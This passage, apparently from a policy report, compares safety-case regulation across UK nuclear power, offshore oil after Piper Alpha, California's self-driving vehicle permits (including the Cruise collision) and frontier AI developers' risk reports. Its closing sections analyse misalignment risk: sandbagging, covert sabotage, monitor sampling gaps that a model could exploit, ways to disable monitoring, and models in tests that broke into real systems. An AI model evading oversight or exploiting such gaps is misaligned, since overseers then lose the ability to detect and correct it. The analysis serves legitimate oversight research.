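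The UK HPR1000 is a reactor proposed for Bradwell in Essex. Its vendor was General Nuclear System, a joint venture between the French company EDF and the Chinese company CGN. Regulators took five years to assess the design. General Nuclear System's *Make a comment* records that the company published a draft pre-construction safety report, an environmental report and a security report when the last and most detailed step began in February 2020. It published amended versions of the safety and environmental reports in January 2021. The regulators accepted the design on 7 February 2022, and the company published its final documents the same day.

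The public versions omit some passages. General Nuclear System's *Final Submissions* cites commercial sensitivity, export controls and the protection of sensitive nuclear information as the reasons. The company decided what to redact, following the regulators' guidance, but the regulators could still require the evidence they needed before accepting the design.

The public made little use of the opportunity. Bradwell B's *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends* reports just over 70 responses in nearly four years and describes this as similar to earlier assessments. People asked about subjects including nuclear waste and climate change. Many wanted to discuss whether Britain should have nuclear power or whether Bradwell was the right place for it, but General Nuclear System's *Common comment themes* explains that the assessment did not cover national policy, the choice of sites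 or any particular power station. The company promised to answer relevant comments within 30 days and passed them all to the regulators with its replies.

The Environment Agency also ran its own twelve-week consultation on its preliminary conclusions. It used its decision documents to answer the points people raised, according to its *Generic design assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor*. The comments may have prompted some of the regulators' questions, but it is hard to trace any change in the reactor to a member of the public. The regulators had more leverage because they could refuse to accept the design. Partway through the assessment, they identified several areas where the vendor had not yet supplied enough evidence, and the vendor had to deal with these before they would accept it.

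Even then, the vendor had no permission to build. A prospective operator still needs a site licence, and by April 2026 nobody had obtained one for the new Bradwell station. ONR lists three earlier designs that passed the same assessment: the UK EPR in 2012, and the AP1000 and UK ABWR in 2017. Of the four designs, only the EPR has gone on to licensed sites, at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C. A favourable review of a published safety case can have very little commercial value if funding or political support disappears.

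After the generic stage, less of the argument is public. The operator and ONR do not normally publish the full safety case for a working station, but ONR does publish reports explaining many of its decisions.

### The American nuclear route

American regulators have traditionally relied more on detailed rules. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a water-cooled reactor's emergency cooling system to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200°F, or about 1,200°C, after a loss of coolant. Applicants show that they meet such rules in a safety analysis report. This resembles a safety case, but American applicants mainly argue that their design complies with the rules, whereas British applicants have to argue that the design is safe enough and that no further precaution is reasonably practicable.

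The American report is also public, except for trade secrets and security details, which the NRC removes before posting it online. People who can show that a plant may affect them can request a hearing before a panel of administrative judges if they raise a specific dispute about the application. The law has traditionally required a hearing before the NRC issues a construction permit, even if nobody objects. British residents can take part in the planning process and comment during Generic Design Assessment, but they have no comparable right to contest the safety case before a judge.

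Detailed rules make it easier for an outsider to see whether a company has complied. They work less well for reactors their writers didn't anticipate, such as one cooled by molten salt. British inspectors can adapt more easily, but outsiders have to trust their judgement. Neither approach has an obviously better safety record. No accident at a commercial power reactor in either country is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation.

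In May 2025 President Trump ordered a reform of the NRC's culture, structure and regulations, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Reconsidering U.S. Radiation Protection Framework Under Executive Order 14300*. Under the order, the NRC must also reconsider its assumption that any amount of radiation carries some risk. In a history of the NRC's earlier reforms, the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports faster licensing but warns that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence. Losing that confidence would hurt companies too, because a licence reassures a plant's neighbours only while they trust the regulator that issued it.

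### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

On 6 July 1988 maintenance workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the open pipe with a metal disc. They had not put the valve back when their shift ended. That evening the platform's other pump stopped, and the night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, started the first pump. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and gas from those pipelines fed the fire. The accident killed 167 men, many of whom died from smoke while waiting in the accommodation block to be rescued.

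Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in November 1990. He traced the leak to a breakdown in the platform's permit-to-work system, through which the night shift should have learned that the pump was out of use. He also criticised the operator, Occidental, for a superficial approach to major hazards. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the accident, but Cullen found such inspections too superficial to test how well a company managed safety.

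Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. He wanted each operator to work out for itself how its installation could suffer a major accident and to present the results in a safety case, as many chemical plants on land already did. He also wanted HSE to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, whose job included promoting oil production. HSE took over in 1991.

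The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Companies had to submit a safety case for every existing installation by November 1993, and after November 1995 they could not operate one unless HSE had accepted its safety case. Among other things, they had to show that a temporary refuge would protect workers from a fire or explosion until they could escape. The government replaced these regulations in 2005 and again in 2015, the second time to implement an EU directive prompted by the Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. The 2015 regulations remain the main rules for British waters.

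Under the current rules, the operator of a production platform submits the safety case, as does the owner of a mobile drilling rig or a floating hotel for workers. HSE reviews it together with the government's offshore environmental regulator. The company must follow the procedures in the accepted version, ask for acceptance again before making a material change, and review the safety case thoroughly at least every five years. It must also have independent specialists check the equipment that prevents major accidents or limits their effects. Permission to extract oil and gas is separate, so a company may have that permission and still be unable to operate its platform because its safety case hasn't been accepted.

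HSE chose the word "acceptance" with some care to mean that the company's approach should control the risks if the company does what it has promised. By accepting a safety case, HSE does not certify that the platform is safe or take over responsibility for it. Inspectors visit later to check whether the company has kept its promises. These visits matter because workers do not always follow written procedures, as happened with the permit-to-work system on Piper Alpha.

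HSE does not publish offshore safety cases, but workers' safety representatives can read them, so the people most exposed to the danger have access to the argument. The company also has to consult these representatives when it prepares or reviews a safety case.

Offshore safety cases seem to get little use. The Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* says they currently run to 400 to 800 pages and argues that companies write documents this long to satisfy a regulator. Companies also hesitate to revise them, because a revision can reopen questions the regulator had already settled. The paper suggests digital safety cases as an alternative and cites Cumbria's low-level nuclear waste store as a site that already has them.

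The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that safety cases should again be documents for operators to use, rather than a paper exercise for approval. Haddon-Cave had found a similar problem in the Nimrod case. In June 2026 ONR replaced two of its safety case guides with a single shorter one (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). ONR's draft principles also cover the use of artificial intelligence, which can produce too much documentation. A company that uses AI to write parts of a safety case should supervise the work properly and tell readers where the AI had a substantial influence.

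### Accident figures before and after

No British offshore installation has had an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since the safety case rules took effect in 1993. This is encouraging, but such accidents were rare before the rules as well. British offshore gas production began in 1967, so the industry had one accident of this size in its first 21 years. If the yearly chance had stayed at 1 in 21, the probability of 33 further years without one would be:

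(1 − 1/21)^33 ≈ 0.20

Even if the safety case rules had achieved nothing, there would have been about a one in five chance of a record this good.

Oil and gas leaks are much more common than disasters and so should be more informative, but no reliable series from before the reforms exists for comparison. HSE began its detailed database of leaks only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. It counted 61 major and significant leaks in 2008–09, then the lowest number since it took over offshore regulation, and 85 the next year. The safety case rules were the same in both years, so other causes can change the figure substantially.

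Several other things changed after Piper Alpha. Companies fitted emergency valves to pipelines and improved their permit systems before the 1992 regulations. HSE replaced the Department of Energy as regulator, and new rules on fire, evacuation and well design followed in the mid-1990s. Oil production later declined, which would tend to reduce leaks, while many platforms grew old, which would tend to increase them. The disaster itself must have frightened managers into taking more care. There is no comparison case with all these changes but no safety cases, so the separate contribution of safety cases is unknown.

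The argument for offshore safety cases therefore depends mostly on how they are supposed to work. An operator that had seriously analysed a gas fire on Piper Alpha would have had to consider what would happen when the connecting pipelines burst and where the crew would shelter. That would probably have saved some of the men who died. The accident figures are consistent with safety cases saving lives but cannot prove that they do.

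### What the regime depends on

A regulator can judge a safety case only if its staff understand the technology about as well as the people who wrote it. Britain has struggled to maintain that expertise. It has not completed a commercial reactor since 1995, and the government admits that the regulators lost experienced people because of the long gap in construction and that their pay for specialists has fallen behind. Charging applicants for the assessment helps with the budget, but training an inspector takes years. Because inspectors only sample the safety case, they also need enough experience to know which parts are likely to be wrong.

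They also need a clearly bounded system to judge. A nuclear licence covers one installation on a mapped site, under one company that controls who enters and what they do there. ONR expects that company to assess the foreseeable risks within its control, including outside threats it can do something about. An offshore platform is similarly self-contained, although its pipelines connect it to others, as Piper Alpha showed. Calder would lose its equivalent of the site boundary if it let people download its model.

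Someone also has to decide how much risk is tolerable, preferably before a particular company's case is under review. Britain's approach grew out of the Sizewell B inquiry, after which HSE published a framework in 1988 that classed risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. In March 2026 the government promised an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear industry should apply those terms, with a report due in June. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late. The same article cites an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, which found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

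Finally, the regulator must be able to refuse, even when refusal is expensive. In 2025–26 ONR placed Hartlepool, a working nuclear power station, under its closest level of attention to force improvements. ONR currently understands the law to bar it from weighing the need for electricity in such decisions. The government plans to change this by giving it a statutory objective to further growth, climate and national security goals. Ministers insist that safety standards will stay in line with international norms, and preventing a reactor from opening also does harm. But Cullen took offshore safety away from the Department of Energy because the same officials were responsible for production, and ONR's inspectors may soon have to consider both safety and production.

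## Self-driving vehicles: permits that depend on a safety case

California licenses self-driving cars based on a safety case, even though their makers cannot fully explain every decision the software makes, because it learned much of its behaviour from data. Unlike a nuclear reactor, which stays on one mapped site, these cars also travel among the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current rules on 28 April 2026. They are probably the closest existing precedent for licensing a product that runs on machine learning.

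The rules use an "operational design domain" instead of a site boundary. This domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather conditions and hours in which a vehicle can drive itself. The company chooses the domain, tests in it and asks for permission to operate there. Before commercial use, the company must also certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside the domain. Calder would struggle to make a similar promise about Calder 3 because customers can ask it about anything.

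### Three permits

A company starts by testing with a trained driver in the seat, moves on to testing without one, and only then applies for "deployment", which includes commercial service. Each stage needs its own permit, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains. The company must also drive a minimum distance on public roads before it can apply for the next one:

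| Type of vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without a driver | Total before driverless deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Light | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Heavy goods (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Truck companies may drive up to 400,000 of the miles required at each stage outside California if they file the same reports on those miles. The previous rules set no required mileage and banned heavy self-driving vehicles from the road, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In June 2026, 36 companies held a permit to test with a driver, but only six had received a permit to test without one. Robotaxi companies must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements,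 which the new rules do not change.

### The safety case and the DMV's decision

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case much as a nuclear engineer would, with the top claim that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Companies need a safety case at every stage, even when a test driver is behind the wheel.

Applicants submit a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which has to include evidence on functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. Functional safety concerns what happens when a part fails. Safety of the intended function concerns accidents in which every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a camera system mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

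The description must also cover at least 14 topics. Some are technical, including the system's design, its integration into the vehicle and the way the company tests it. Others concern how the company manages safety, maintains its fleet, investigates incidents and deals with the aftermath of a crash. Four apply only when there is no driver in the seat: the operational design domain, remote assistance, dealings with the emergency services and misuse by passengers. On remote assistance, for example, the company has to state the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the person helping it, and describe how it tested that the vehicle copes with those delays. If a company thinks a topic doesn't apply, it has to explain why.

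The California DMV has ten business days to check that an application for a testing permit is complete. Its staff then review the substance and may consult outside experts. They must give the company a reasonable chance to correct any deficiency before they refuse. A deployment application takes longer, and the company has up to a year to complete or correct it. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to approve the application if the paperwork is in order and the company's testing has satisfied the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for a hearing before the DMV's director or a representative.

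The rules never define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington points out. California has no equivalent of ONR's numerical levels or the ALARP test. This gives the DMV a lot of discretion, but companies and the public cannot tell in advance how safe a vehicle has to be.

A company needs new approval to change the level of automation, the type of road, the geographic area, or the days and hours of operation; to have a permit restriction lifted; to add a make or model of vehicle; or to raise the top speed by more than 15 mph. Each application requires a current safety case and more testing, with a minimum of 25,000 miles for an ordinary light vehicle and 250,000 miles for a heavy one.

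A new version of the driving software isn't on the list. A company could therefore retrain the system that decides when to brake and continue under its existing permit, as long as it keeps to the same streets, hours and vehicles. An offshore operator would have to ask HSE to accept its safety case again before making a material change of this kind. Testing permits last two years, but deployment permits have no expiry date, and the rules don't require a periodic review like the one offshore every five years.

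### Industry's objections and the DMV's answers

The California DMV originally proposed a rule closer to the offshore one, requiring companies to submit a modified safety case within ten business days of any material change to its main elements. Companies objected that "material" was undefined and that substantiating every change would be a burden. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV dropped the requirement and will rely on the description filed with each application, plus its power to request another one. It could have defined "material" instead, so that it would receive updates that might reveal a problem without first having to suspect one and ask.

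Companies also opposed having to send all the evidence behind their safety cases. The DMV agreed that this material could be long and highly technical, and asked only for an account of how the evidence supports the argument. It removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case because a company should keep refining the case for as long as the system is in use. It also stopped demanding "compliance with" standards, since no single standard covers automated driving, and instead requires companies to say which standards and methods they used.

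The California DMV was less accommodating about outside reviewers, who companies worried would learn their trade secrets. It replied that state law encourages it to consult specialists, that their contracts require confidentiality, and that public-records law exempts trade secrets. It also rejected a complaint, reported by Covington, that its safety case requirement went beyond industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products.

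Companies persuaded the DMV to drop disengagement reports, which counted how often a test driver or the system itself switched off automated driving. The DMV accepted that the counts included routine and precautionary interventions and were of little use for judging safety. Companies testing with a driver now report a takeover only if it follows a malfunction serious enough to stop the system driving reliably. The new figure should be more relevant, but it depends on the company's own judgement of what counts as a malfunction. The DMV now also collects figures on hard braking and cars stuck in traffic lanes, which are easier to define.

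### What the public can read

The rules don't require a company to publish its safety case, and people who live where the vehicles operate have no right to read it. The company must publish a plan for police and firefighters on how to approach the vehicle, immobilise it where possible and get passengers out. Local authorities receive a list of the roads and the start date. The DMV must also give public notice of an application to deploy driverless vehicles, then wait at least 30 days before approving it.

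The federal arrangement is almost the reverse. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has encouraged companies for nearly a decade to produce Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments. Companies post these online, but not as part of any application for permission. NHTSA doesn't approve or comment on them, and Covington describes most as high-level narratives about the company's products. A company loses nothing by leaving out its weakest evidence, because no official will ask for it.

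Some companies have published more than this. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released the framework of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Outsiders can search the framework for missing hazards, but they can't check whether the claims are true because the public version leaves out the evidence. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, explained its method in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. It has also released crash figures that outside researchers can compare with those of human drivers.

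### What 50,000 miles can establish

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles, so there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a light vehicle completes its 50,000 miles without a death. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper bound on its rate of fatal crashes is:

3 / 50,000 = 0.00006 per mile, or 6,000 per 100 million miles

This is about 5,000 times the human rate. The heavier requirements do better but still fall far short:

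| Miles without a fatal crash | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Multiple of the US death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 million | 300 | 250 |
| 250 million | 1.2 | 1 |

A car that killed people at 100 times the rate of human drivers would have about a 94% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a death. To bring the upper bound on its cars' death rate down to the human rate, a company would need to drive 250 million miles without a fatal crash. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, more than 11 years.

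Even these bounds are too generous. During the first stage a test driver takes over when something goes wrong, so those miles partly reflect the driver's skill. The company may also change the software, and miles driven on an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the two behave alike.

Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Even if no one had died in those miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be about four times the national rate. Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can measure their rate sooner. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than typical human drivers on those streets, but Waymo could collect it only after it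 had permission to drive there.

The mileage rule is still useful for finding common faults. If a car gets stuck in traffic once every 5,000 miles on average, it should get stuck about ten times in 50,000 miles. For rare accidents, the DMV has to rely on the rest of the safety case, especially whether the company thought of the right hazards. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), had completed several million driverless miles when one of its cars met a hazard that its software handled very badly.

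### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

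Cruise's staff already knew about the dragging when they met DMV and federal officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video they showed its officials ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned that it had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it all. The firm found no intention to deceive regulators, but it confirmed that staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out. Cruise had also left the dragging out of the account it gave journalists.

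On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect, but left it free to test with a driver. The order was a suspension, not a revocation as the California State Assembly describes it. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned.

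The penalties came later and concerned what Cruise had reported. On 30 September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's early crash reports had omitted the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deal that deferred prosecution. The California Public Utilities Commission had separately imposed a $112,500 penalty.

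GM stopped funding its Cruise robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, which the Assembly's paper wrongly dates to October. In its announcement, GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, which never got its driverless permits back.

Cruise might not have survived the crash even if it had reported it fully. The DMV's suspension did far more damage than the fines, and the DMV gave two grounds for it: the cars were not safe for public operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The fines all punished false or incomplete reporting, but they came to about $2 million, a trivial sum for GM.

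The three weeks between the crash and the suspension don't settle the question either. The DMV didn't know about the dragging for up to the first 11 days, so its inaction then shows only how it treated the milder accident it had heard about. It suspended the permits 11 days after it received the full video, when it knew about both the dragging and the omission. An earlier case suggests that a crash can be enough. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign after its driving system shut down. Pony.ai corrected the fault promptly and nobody accused it of hiding anything, but the DMV still took away its permission to test without a driver.

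Full disclosure would therefore probably not have prevented Cruise's suspension, but it might have shortened it. Cruise identified a software fix within weeks, but it was harder to restore officials' confidence in its reports, which they would have relied on when deciding whether to let the cars back. The concealment also directly affected safety, because hundreds of cars with the same software stayed on the road while the DMV lacked the information it needed to judge them.

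Before the 2026 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. Under the new rules, it can order a smaller fleet, a smaller area, shorter hours or the return of a human driver, and lift the restriction once the company has shown with data that it has fixed the problem. The DMV normally gives 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit. It can act immediately if the vehicles pose an imminent hazard, or if a company with a deployment permit has misrepresented safety information.

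### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, conduct like Cruise's could be a crime under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information it should have given them. The penalties are higher if the offence is connected to a death or serious injury, and senior managers can be liable too. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find the cause without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do.

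The government must authorise each type of self-driving vehicle, and a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is not liable for driving offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is clearer than "unreasonable risk" and stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. However, nobody keeps accident statistics for careful and competent drivers, so the government will have to decide how to measure their safety.

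The Law Commissions, whose review led to the Act, recommended that companies submit a safety case for authorisation. Parliament left such details to later regulations. Ministers planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so California has much more experience of what happens after a permit is granted.

### The first heavy trucks and the Teamsters' lawsuit

California gave its first permits for heavy self-driving trucks to Aurora and Kodiak AI (Lockridge, 2026). Kodiak received its permit on 13 August 2026, according to Truckers News' *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California* (2026). Both companies must keep a driver behind the wheel and avoid any road with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses. Both were already running driverless trucks in Texas, Kodiak since January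 2025 and Aurora since May 2025, according to The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*.

By then the Teamsters, a union with 250,000 members in California, had already challenged the rules in court. On 5 August the union asked a judge in Alameda County to set them aside. State law requires a full economic assessment for any rule with an impact of more than $50 million in a year, and the DMV had put the cost of these rules at $5.8 million. The union estimates direct costs of almost $288 million in the first year, mostly from truck companies investing in the state, according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. The union also fears for the jobs of more than 200,000 drivers.

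The union also argues that the DMV failed to weigh the danger to other road users, but its main complaint is that the public never saw a proper account of the economic effects. A safety case can't address that complaint because it doesn't cover jobs. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco disputes that the DMV rushed. He told the Los Angeles Times that the decision followed more than a year of proposals, hearings and revisions (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*, 2026).

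The companies also face a political risk. California's legislature voted in 2023 to require a human operator in autonomous trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Xavier Becerra campaigned for governor on a promise to reverse the DMV's rules. Aurora and Kodiak could satisfy the DMV at every stage and still lose their permits if a court or a new governor overturned the rules that authorize them.

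## What AI developers publish about the risks of their models

New disclosure laws set a minimum for what AI developers must publish about the risks of their models. Beyond that, each developer decides how much to publish, and the leading companies have made very different choices. In California, a developer can release a model without showing an official a safety case, while a robotaxi company must describe its safety case before its cars can drive themselves.

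### The documents in late 2026

The last column of this table gives each company's overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

| Developer | Safety framework | Main public documents on its models | Grade, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | System cards; risk reports on all its models | C+ |
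| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | System cards, with summaries of safeguards | C |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Model cards; reports on tests under the framework | C |
| Meta | Published, with more detail in 2026 | Safety results for individual models | D+ |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Risk Management Framework | Model cards | F |
| DeepSeek | None | Technical reports | F |

Alibaba and Z.ai, two other leading Chinese developers, had no published framework either when the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Anthropic has revised its policy several times this year, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

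Some companies also report incidents. OpenAI regularly describes malicious uses of its models that it has disrupted. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers nine months of misuse in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biology. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common misuse is.

In 2025 some developers published risk documentation for their models late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

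All three companies have published more since. Google issued a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its framework in November 2025. OpenAI set up a public page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, and the Future of Life Institute now ranks the company first for risk assessment. xAI published its Risk Management Framework in August 2025, but the institute's reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh.

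### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's risk reports come closest to published safety cases. Their most developed argument concerns the risk that a misaligned model working inside a company or government will use its access to tamper with systems or decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might, for example, alter the results of safety research.

In February 2026 Anthropic based this argument on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Experience with earlier models and with the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous hidden goals. Tests of the model's behaviour had found none. The model wasn't capable enough to have undermined those tests. It also had limited ability to reason without writing its thoughts down, where monitors could read them.

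Anthropic then described its safeguards, mainly internal monitoring and security controls, and examined eight ways a disaster could happen. In one, a model copies itself to outside computers, and in another it poisons its successors' training data. The company rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

By August Anthropic had expanded the argument to eight claims. It now covered two newer models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, sets out the reasoning as a calculation. For each type of misalignment:

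risk = probability × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic fills in most of the terms with words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across a wide range of inputs | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular contexts | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

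The company has already seen its models misbehave, so the first probability is high, but it doesn't think this misbehaviour would be catastrophic. The probabilities in the other two rows are harder to support because they concern problems that nobody has found.

Most of the ratings depend on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If a model could hide sabotage, it would be much less reassuring that nobody had seen any. Anthropic's evidence is that its models do badly in tests of reasoning silently and disguising their actions. Sandbagging is a problem here too, because a model that recognised the tests might do badly on purpose.

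Anthropic also disclosed a training fault that weakens the claim. The written reasoning of several models had leaked into their grading. Such reasoning is most useful to monitors if training never rewards or punishes it, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever scores well. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes estimates that the fault affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Mythos 5 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such leaks before it found more.

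### How much the monitoring can catch

The other main support is a four-step argument. A misaligned model would probably try to do harm many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is watching, monitoring would detect at least one, and the company would then stop the rest.

The chances of noticing depend heavily on where the attempts happen. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a quarter of the potentially consequential actions taken through its most common coding agents. For other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, the company samples only 0.2%. Suppose a monitor recognises half of the harmful actions it reads, and a model makes 20 independent attempts. The chance of catching at least one is:

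1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.5)^20 ≈ 93% with a quarter sampled

1 − (1 − 0.002 × 0.5)^20 ≈ 2% with 0.2% sampled

thezvi notes that Anthropic admits to some simple ways of disabling its monitoring, and to gaps that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict. A misaligned model that knew which traffic Anthropic samples lightly could misbehave there. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 and Model 2 to guess the most important weaknesses, neither named these. This is mildly reassuring if the models were trying.

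Anthropic filters alerts before any human sees them. The second stage of filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. Staff then read around 50 cases a week.

Events in 2026 gave Anthropic a reason to doubt the third step. During cybersecurity tests, some of its models had unintended internet access and broke into real systems. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The argument mainly covers everyday internal use rather than evaluations, but these incidents show that a serious event can go unnoticed in the company's logs for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*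 reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still justified "very low", but chose "low" because the incidents had made it less certain. thezvi found even this hard to follow, because one of the eight claims rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic also has not strictly defined where "very low" ends, so two readers could agree with every rating and still disagree about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

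### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed an appendix from the public version of the February report, though the contents list still includes it. In August the company withheld all details of an incident that bears directly on the misalignment argument.

The public knows about this because Anthropic asked an instance of its own model, Mythos 5, to review the misalignment section. The instance spent 24 minutes checking the draft against internal messages, documents and code, The Next Web reports. It described the section as candid overall, but judged the missing incident to be among the most informative about alignment and suggested that Anthropic could have published it in abstract form. It also found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report.

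A review by the model being assessed is not independent, though in this case it produced specific criticisms. Readers still can't tell whether the incident would change the conclusion. A nuclear inspector who found such a gap could demand the missing pages before giving permission.

### The contractors missing from the February report

Anthropic's February assessment of biological weapons left out a hazard, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider the most dangerous mistake in aviation. The company argued that its stronger models had filters to block dangerous requests, backed by monitoring, bug bounties and checks on users who needed exemptions. It rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

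From May 2025 to April 2026, however, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, mostly for open-ended conversations. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious requests, so nobody reviewed those requests at the time.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A disaster resulting from the gap is therefore unlikely, though this conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right conversations.

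In August Anthropic changed its February rating to "low" and acknowledged that the discovery had made it think other, still unknown problems of this kind were more likely. The correction was candid, but it also showed that the public, and perhaps the managers who approved the February report, had relied for months on a description of safeguards that omitted 50,000 people.

### Reviews at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

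Google DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Since September 2025 the company has promised to carry out what it calls a "safety case" review before it releases a model that reaches one of these levels. The review includes a detailed analysis of how the company has made the risk manageable. The promise also covers large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Outsiders can read the model card and a summary of the tests, but the framework doesn't commit the company to publishing the review.

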